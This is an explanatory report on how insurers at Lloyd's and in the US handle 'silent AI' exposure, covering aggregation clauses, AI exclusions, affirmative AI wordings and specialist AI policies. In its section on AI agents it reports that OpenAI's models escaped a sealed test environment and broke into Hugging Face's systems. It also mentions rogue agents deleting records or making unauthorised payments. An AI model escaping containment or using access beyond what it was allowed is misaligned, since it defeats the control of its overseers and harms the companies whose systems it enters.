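Insurers sometimes pay more when losses count as separate claims. Suppose the error costs 100 business customers £100,000 each, and the £5 million limit applies to each claim. The insurer pays £9 million if the losses count as 100 claims, at £90,000 each, but £5 million if they count as one. Insurers and policyholders may therefore each argue for one reading of the clause in one case and the opposite reading in another.

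The answer depends on the policy's aggregation clause, which sets out when several losses count as one claim. The House of Lords considered a similar problem in *Lloyds TSB General Insurance Holdings v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003). A bank had paid more than £125 million to some 22,000 customers after mis-selling pensions. No customer had received more than £35,000, well below the policy's deductible of £1 million per claim. The bank argued that all the claims came from its failure to train its sales staff. The Lords held that this failure did not make them a single claim, because the clause required a common act or omission that itself created the liability. Other clauses use broader wording, such as "originating cause", and could give a different result.

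With a chatbot, the company would probably argue that one flaw in one system caused the errors, while the insurer would point to 10,000 separate conversations. The insurer's argument is stronger if the chatbot answered some customers correctly, which can happen because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The LMA's study of professional indemnity said only that applying an aggregation clause to a tool's repeated errors could be difficult. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan expect insurers to tighten these clauses.

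### AI under the existing cyber clauses

AI is software, and almost every policy at Lloyd's now has a clause about cyber losses. In its 2024 review, the Lloyd's Market Association treated AI as part of a "Computer System", a defined term in many of its model clauses. Hughes agreed that common definitions like this are "certain" to include generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Some policies that never mention AI may therefore already cover or exclude losses from it.

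On this reading, a property policy with LMA5401, the full cyber exclusion, would not cover a factory fire that starts when an AI controller malfunctions. Martha Bane, who heads Gallagher's property practice, thinks instead that current definitions in property policies would not make damage by AI a cyber loss, so insurers would probably pay for it as ordinary physical damage. Bane may have had American policies in mind, but the London wording is open to argument too. If a model runs as designed and chooses a dangerous route for a robot, that may not be a Cyber Incident, because the system has arguably not failed and nobody has clearly made an error in using it.

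It can also be unclear whether professional indemnity policies cover AI losses. The LMA's study warned that a broad cyber exclusion may not remove cover for AI-assisted advice if the computer was incidental to the professional's service. Browne Jacobson thought that an exclusion for software failure could apply to a hallucination, which is false output presented as fact. Insurers wrote most of these clauses before the recent growth in AI use, and the firm considered it a matter of chance whether the clauses match what underwriters want today.

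### How far the cyber comparison holds

Insurers know roughly as little about their clients' use of AI as they once knew about cyber exposure. Underwriters told the LMA that they often don't know whether a client uses AI at all, and that they collect little data on it. Sometimes the client doesn't know either, because employees use unapproved tools. Without this information, insurers can hardly price the risk.

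But "unpriced" describes AI losses less exactly than it describes NotPetya. Merck's property insurers did not think they were covering malware, whereas a professional indemnity insurer means to cover bad advice and already allows for some in its premium. The LMA's survey report compared reliance on AI to reliance on junior staff who prepare tax calculations or legal research. Chubb's guide *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* calls AI a "multiplier of existing insured perils". If this is right, the insurer has not taken on an entirely unknown kind of loss, though its premium may be wrong because AI changes how often errors happen or how far they spread. AI could also make professionals more accurate, which the survey did not measure.

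AI is also harder than cyber risk to separate from everything else a client does. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC told Insurance Insider that with silent cyber, "You could wall that off," although the disputes over LMA5400 and LMA5401 suggest that the separation was never very neat. A ransomware attack is an event with a date, whereas AI may have contributed to any of a client's ordinary work, such as advice, hiring decisions and customer service. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as one of causation. The usual question in silent cyber is whether a cyber event caused another kind of loss, but a court may have to decide whether AI caused the loss, was the tool or the product involved, or was only part of the background.

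AI risk most resembles cyber risk in its dependence on a few suppliers. NotPetya spread from one accounting program. Many businesses now build on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Leung and colleagues examined 55 AI threats and concluded that this concentration is the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one client but would struggle to price a developer's mistake that hit many clients at once.

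Insurance Insider's sources expected silent AI losses to build up slowly across several kinds of liability insurance, with no single event to expose them the way NotPetya had exposed silent cyber.

Both could be right, because a shared cause can produce claims suddenly or gradually. An outage at a model provider would interrupt thousands of businesses at once. Farley compares this to a cloud platform failure, where clients could only wait a few hours for service to return. But an update could also make a popular model misstate a rule on tax relief, and accountants at hundreds of firms could rely on it within the same month. Their clients might discover the mistakes over several years, as tax authorities review their returns. Insurers would see a gradual rise in ordinary negligence claims and might miss the connection. A slow build-up is therefore weak evidence that the losses are independent.

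The worst versions of this scenario are open to doubt, partly because firms use different models and versions, ask them different questions, and check the answers with varying care. No known failure of a shared model has yet produced insured losses on the scale of NotPetya. Baiju Devani of Armilla says AI will create a systemic event and only the timing is uncertain. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Devani's company sells AI insurance through Lloyd's, with backing from insurers and reinsurers including Chaucer and Swiss Re.

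### Evidence on the size of the exposure

The LMA surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no underwriting or claims data to use. It wrote 65 loss scenarios and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Only four scenarios received enough answers to analyse, and none had more than 19. The LMA scored each for viability (whether clients already use AI in a way that could cause the loss) and magnitude (how much of the policy limit the loss might use up), then multiplied the two scores.

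| Scenario | Viability, out of 5 | Magnitude, out of 5 | Overall impact, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity: wrong AI advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| Cyber: AI malfunction stops a system | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Accident and health: self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Product recall: AI designs or makes a defective product | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

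The underwriters were only moderately worried. In the professional indemnity scenario, 89% thought that clients' risk management was adequate, though 58% thought a loss might reach the full policy limit. So few people answered that 58% is at most 11 of them. The LMA also told respondents to assume that the policy covered the loss, so the scores don't measure how much of the exposure is silent.

Gallagher's survey of more than 1,200 businesses included insurance professionals for the first time in 2026. One in five of these professionals said a client had suffered a loss or made a claim because of AI in the past year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Of those who reported one, just over half said insurance had covered the loss in full, 44% said in part, and 3% said not at all. Because these figures are shares of respondents, and the question combined losses with insurance claims, they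 do not show how many claims insurers received or paid.

In Gallagher's *Classes of business insurance professionals expect to see losses*, insurance professionals most often expected AI losses in cyber insurance (33%) and product liability (30%), while only 8% named property. Gallagher warned that the industry had once underestimated the physical damage that cyber incidents could cause.

Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Testudo, a company that sells AI liability insurance, counted more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. They found growth of 978% from 2021 to 2025, but a huge percentage increase was almost inevitable because the starting point was before the release of ChatGPT. Patent and copyright cases made up about 23% of the total. Araullo cites researchers at George Washington University who found far fewer cases,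 with AI incidents leading to just over 150 American lawsuits in five years. The difference probably comes from what each group counted, and neither group counted insurance claims.

Many of the organisations warning about silent AI also sell related products or services. Armilla and Testudo offer AI cover, and Gallagher Re's *Artificial intelligence liability risks* advertises the firm's reviews of insurers' silent AI exposure. Their warnings may still be right, but the LMA, which has less to gain from alarm, found underwriters fairly calm.

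Gallagher, citing MIT's AI Incident Tracker, says that malicious actors have so far caused the overwhelming majority of incidents with direct losses above $1 million. Losses from attacks are the ones cyber insurers are most willing to cover explicitly. Wrong advice and biased decisions account for fewer of the large losses on record, and existing policy wording is less clear about them.

No public count of paid or disputed AI insurance claims appears to exist. Hughes gave no figure, and Insurance Insider wrote in June 2026 that data on AI claims in liability insurance had "barely surfaced". Farley says that "the claims are out there", but Gallagher's article identifies none. Some may be hard to find because insurers record them under existing categories. An insurer that pays a claim over a solicitor's AI-invented citations will probably record it as professional negligence, and nobody will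 count it as an AI loss unless someone asks where the citations came from.

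## AI exclusions and explicit AI cover, 2025 to 2026

American insurers began asking regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI losses. In London, several insurers have instead added wording that confirms cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* described this split in October 2026. The split is rough, since many large insurers do business in both places.

### The American exclusions

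The American insurer W. R. Berkley went furthest with its 2025 "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley meant it for directors' and officers' insurance, E&O insurance and fiduciary liability insurance, which protects people who manage benefit plans.

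On 23 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. But AIG told the Financial Times that it "has no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time". Great American does not appear to have replied publicly, and Insurance Journal could not reach Berkley for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

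Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, then published three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, all with a January 2026 edition date. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the American association of independent insurance agents, sets out their scope:

| Form | Insurance it changes | Losses excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
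|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is less than a page long. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses".

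### Permission to exclude, and actual use

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a report in The Information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* named Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and reported that some exclusions took effect as early as January. Chubb's guide, however, calls AI a multiplier of risks that insurers already cover. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

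These numbers count permissions to use an exclusion, and AIG's reply shows that an insurer may seek approval just to have the option. One insurance group can also file the same exclusion through several subsidiaries and in many states. The numbers do not include much of the surplus lines market, where insurers take on unusual risks and generally do not need a regulator to approve their wording. Big "I" reported that some of those insurers were already using AI exclusions.

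There is little evidence of insurers actually using the exclusions. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies, and the Australian trade article *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions, but neither gives a number. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO forms immediately, but Testudo sells the cover that the forms remove. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

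CSIS also cites a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that checks 14 AI risks against eight kinds of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". Many of these gaps have nothing to do with AI, because one kind of insurance rarely pays for losses that another kind is meant to cover. For example, companies have long needed specialist insurance against patent claims, whether or not AI was involved. CSIS therefore goes too far in treating the table as evidence that insurers are retreating.

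An insurer can reduce AI cover without adding an explicit AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers may do so by narrowing definitions or revising the basic policy, and that clients may discover the change only when they claim.

### One surveyor's report under an absolute exclusion

In April 2026 Hopkins showed the LMA's Wordings Forum a specimen absolute exclusion. It closely follows Berkley's published wording, and its references to federal and state law suggest an American origin. Hopkins also listed other approaches, including endorsements and standalone AI policies, so the presentation is not evidence that London insurers had adopted the exclusion.

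The specimen is broad, starting with its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. Most of the definition comes from the European Union's AI Act, but the specimen drops the Act's reference to autonomy. A spam filter, a phone's predictive text and an automated house valuation could qualify. A spreadsheet that applies a fixed formula probably would not, because it infers nothing.

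The exclusion then applies to any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI. The law firm Shumaker points out in *The New AI Coverage Fight* that under "arising out of", AI need not be the only cause of the loss. PLUS (2026), an association for professional liability insurance professionals, contrasts such wording with an exclusion of claims "for" a particular kind of harm. Suppose shareholders sue directors for mismanagement after a fatal accident. Their claim is for financial loss, but it arises out of a death, so an absolute bodily injury exclusion can remove cover even for the directors' legal costs.

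Finally, the specimen exclusion applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so the client need not have used AI itself. If criminals deceived a finance director with a deepfake, as happened to Arup's staff, and shareholders then sued the director, the insurer could rely on the criminals' use of AI to refuse the claim.

Consider a surveyor who inspects a house and fails to warn the buyer about subsidence. The repairs cost £80,000 and the buyer sues for negligence. An ordinary professional indemnity policy with no AI clause would normally cover the claim. If the insurer adds the specimen exclusion, the result depends on how AI came into the work:

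| What happened | Cover with the specimen exclusion |
|---|---|
| The surveyor noted the cracks, but an AI tool left them out of the draft and the surveyor did not notice | None |
| The surveyor missed the cracks, and an AI tool only improved the prose | Disputed |
| The surveyor used no AI, but relied on another firm's AI-generated ground report that was wrong | Probably none |
| Nobody used AI, but the buyer alleges that the surveyor did | Disputed, because the exclusion includes "alleged" use |

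In the second case, the insurer would say that the buyer is suing over a document written with AI, and that the exclusion expressly mentions generating content. The surveyor would reply that the mistake happened during the inspection, before the AI tool was involved. The surveyor seems to have the better argument, especially in a court that reads exclusions as narrowly as New Jersey's did in the Merck case. But the wording gives the insurer grounds to dispute the claim, and the surveyor may have to pay for a defence in the meantime.

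The last case looks perverse because the buyer's lawyer can affect the surveyor's insurance by adding a sentence to the claim. CSIS makes the same criticism of Berkley's wording. However, a buyer who wants to be paid has good reason to leave that sentence out.

The profession's minimum terms may protect a British surveyor from such an exclusion, but a consultant in an unregulated field has no such protection.

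### Narrower forms, and the problem of AI agents

The ISO forms would not affect the surveyor's claim, because they change general liability policies and the buyer is claiming a financial loss caused by bad professional advice. They also apply only to generative AI, although the edge of that category is unclear. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves an entire run of defective products. The system was trained on data, but it is hard to say whether a verdict of "pass" counts as a "response" under the definition. If it does, the forms exclude claims arising from much ordinary factory automation.

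The forms may also seem not to apply to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as producing text. On 10 July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The existing definition probably includes most agents, though, because it depends on what a system can do, and an agent built on a language model can create content even if something else it did caused the damage. The larger gap is in the kind of insurance the three forms change. An agent that deletes records or makes unauthorised payments mainly causes financial loss, which general liability insurance usually does not cover anyway. Those claims are more likely to be made under cyber and E&O policies, which the forms do not change.

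Old policy definitions could still defeat such a claim. According to CSIS, a review of the Hugging Face incident recommended that companies check how their policies define "user". About 700 security executives contributed to the review. If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, estimated in a July report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent. It wrote the report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and all three companies would benefit from a larger market for AI cover.

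### Explicit cover in London

The LMA does not appear to have published a model AI exclusion, and in June 2026 it was reportedly waiting for the market to ask for a clause. By then, some insurers had decided to confirm cover themselves. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines that month, according to CSIS. In September, CFC extended this to its packages for investment managers and other financial institutions, with new wording that affirms cover for AI-related cyber threats.

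Beazley announced affirmative AI wording for its cyber and technology E&O policies on 17 September. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) described it as addressing risks "already covered within existing cyber cover". By that description, Beazley has removed some uncertainty without taking on much new risk. Alessandro Lezzi, Beazley's head of cyber risks, said clients were protected in a cyber attack, "AI-driven or otherwise". This assurance does not help a retailer whose chatbot promises the wrong discount, because the retailer has not suffered an attack. The technology E&O wording may help a software company that sells a faulty chatbot, but the retailer would need its own liability insurance.

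Affirmative wording can also leave clients worse off. Fenwick warns that an endorsement listing the AI losses it covers may narrow a policy that previously covered losses regardless of cause. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement of October 2024 covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not for those that merely use ChatGPT. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, says insurers typically attach conditions or sublimits to AI extensions. A sublimit caps the payment for one kind of loss below the policy's main limit.

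### AI cover sold separately

Armilla and Testudo sell policies for the losses that cyber insurance tends to leave out. Both do so as Lloyd's coverholders.

Armilla's policy can pay out when an AI system underperforms, hallucinates or breaches regulations, even without a cyber attack. It covers up to $25 million per client, according to CSIS, which also names Axis Capital as a backer. This kind of cover needs an agreed standard of performance. Munich Re, which has sold a version since 2018, agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the client and pays if the system misses it.

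Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, waits for someone to make a claim against its client. The policy is "claims-made", so what matters is when the claim arrives. Big "I" lists what it covers:

- another party's financial loss from AI errors;
- defamation and infringement of copyright or trademarks;
- bodily injury and property damage;
- unintended disclosure of protected information in AI output.

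This would suit the retailer with the faulty chatbot, and it restores much of the cover that CG 40 47 removes. It does not appear to cover the client's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a database that an AI agent has deleted. Testudo also turns away companies that develop generative AI, sell it as a service or customise foundation models for particular uses, on the grounds that technology E&O insurance already covers developers and vendors. That reasoning weakens as insurers add AI exclusions to E&O policies.

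The limits on explicit AI cover are small for a large company. CSIS puts the maximum for specialist AI insurance products at $25–50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic told the Financial Times that AI output was "too much of a black box". Mosaic insures some software with AI features but has declined to cover risks from large language models. Lam argues that exclusions keep insurance available, because an underwriter who cannot exclude an unknown risk may refuse the client altogether.

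CSIS supports the insurers' case by pointing to the range of losses so far, from about C$800 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. It attributes these losses and Arup's to AI "confidently generating false content", and grouping them this way leaves an underwriter with no typical loss to work from. But Air Canada's chatbot gave bad advice, criminals defrauded Arup, and Anthropic faced a copyright claim. Insurers already price these three kinds of risk separately, and the range of losses within each would be narrower.

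Insurers have a better argument in their lack of information about clients, because the clients most eager for AI cover may be those with the riskiest systems. Insurers can reduce this problem by asking questions, and Hopkins suggested asking who checks the output, what their qualifications are, and how contracts divide liability. Beazley already asks about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Insurers still need to check the answers. Testudo promises clients that they will not face "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes it harder to assess the risks it takes on, although its policy is easier to buy as a result.

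Brokers oppose the broadest exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, warned on 15 October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle also pointed to "very limited claim activity to date". That is a reason not to rush into exclusions, but it also gives underwriters few claims from which to calculate a premium.

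Doyle's colleague Nick Studer made the stronger argument. Studer said most AI risk either develops from an existing risk or exposes a flaw in an existing product. In the first case, he said, it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of a loss. With the surveyor's report, for example, the insurer and the client could spend more on deciding what the AI tool contributed than on the subsidence. The specimen's wording supports this part of Marsh's complaint.

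Competition may restrain insurers more than the brokers' arguments do. The market in 2026 is soft, meaning insurers have capital to spare and compete for clients on price and terms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects rapid adoption of AI exclusions in some form, but told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers might charge for the risk instead. Competition would also explain why an insurer might get an exclusion approved but not use it. Approval costs little, while the first insurer to impose the exclusion may lose clients to a rival. If a large AI loss occurred or prices rose, insurers with approved wording could start using it at the next renewal.

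### What Lloyd's itself has required

No Lloyd's bulletin appears to do for AI what Y5258 did for cyber. Lloyd's also briefs its market in presentations, but a presentation, unlike a bulletin, would not oblige syndicates to change their policies. These presentations include market messages in May and November 2026. Lloyd's published the recording and slides of the latest, *Q4 Market Message 2026* (2026), on 26 November.

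The market appears to be aware of the problem despite the absence of a rule. Managing agents' boards rank AI second only to geopolitical risk, according to CSIS, and 86% of underwriters at Lloyd's expect their clients to use more AI over the next two to three years. *How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling* (Jones, 2026), by the chief executive of the International Underwriting Association, discusses how AI is exposing gaps in existing cover.

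A syndicate can currently confirm AI cover, exclude it where the law and professional minimum terms allow, or leave the policy silent on AI. Lloyd's therefore still accepts a surveyor's policy that does not mention AI, provided it specifies whether cyber losses are covered.
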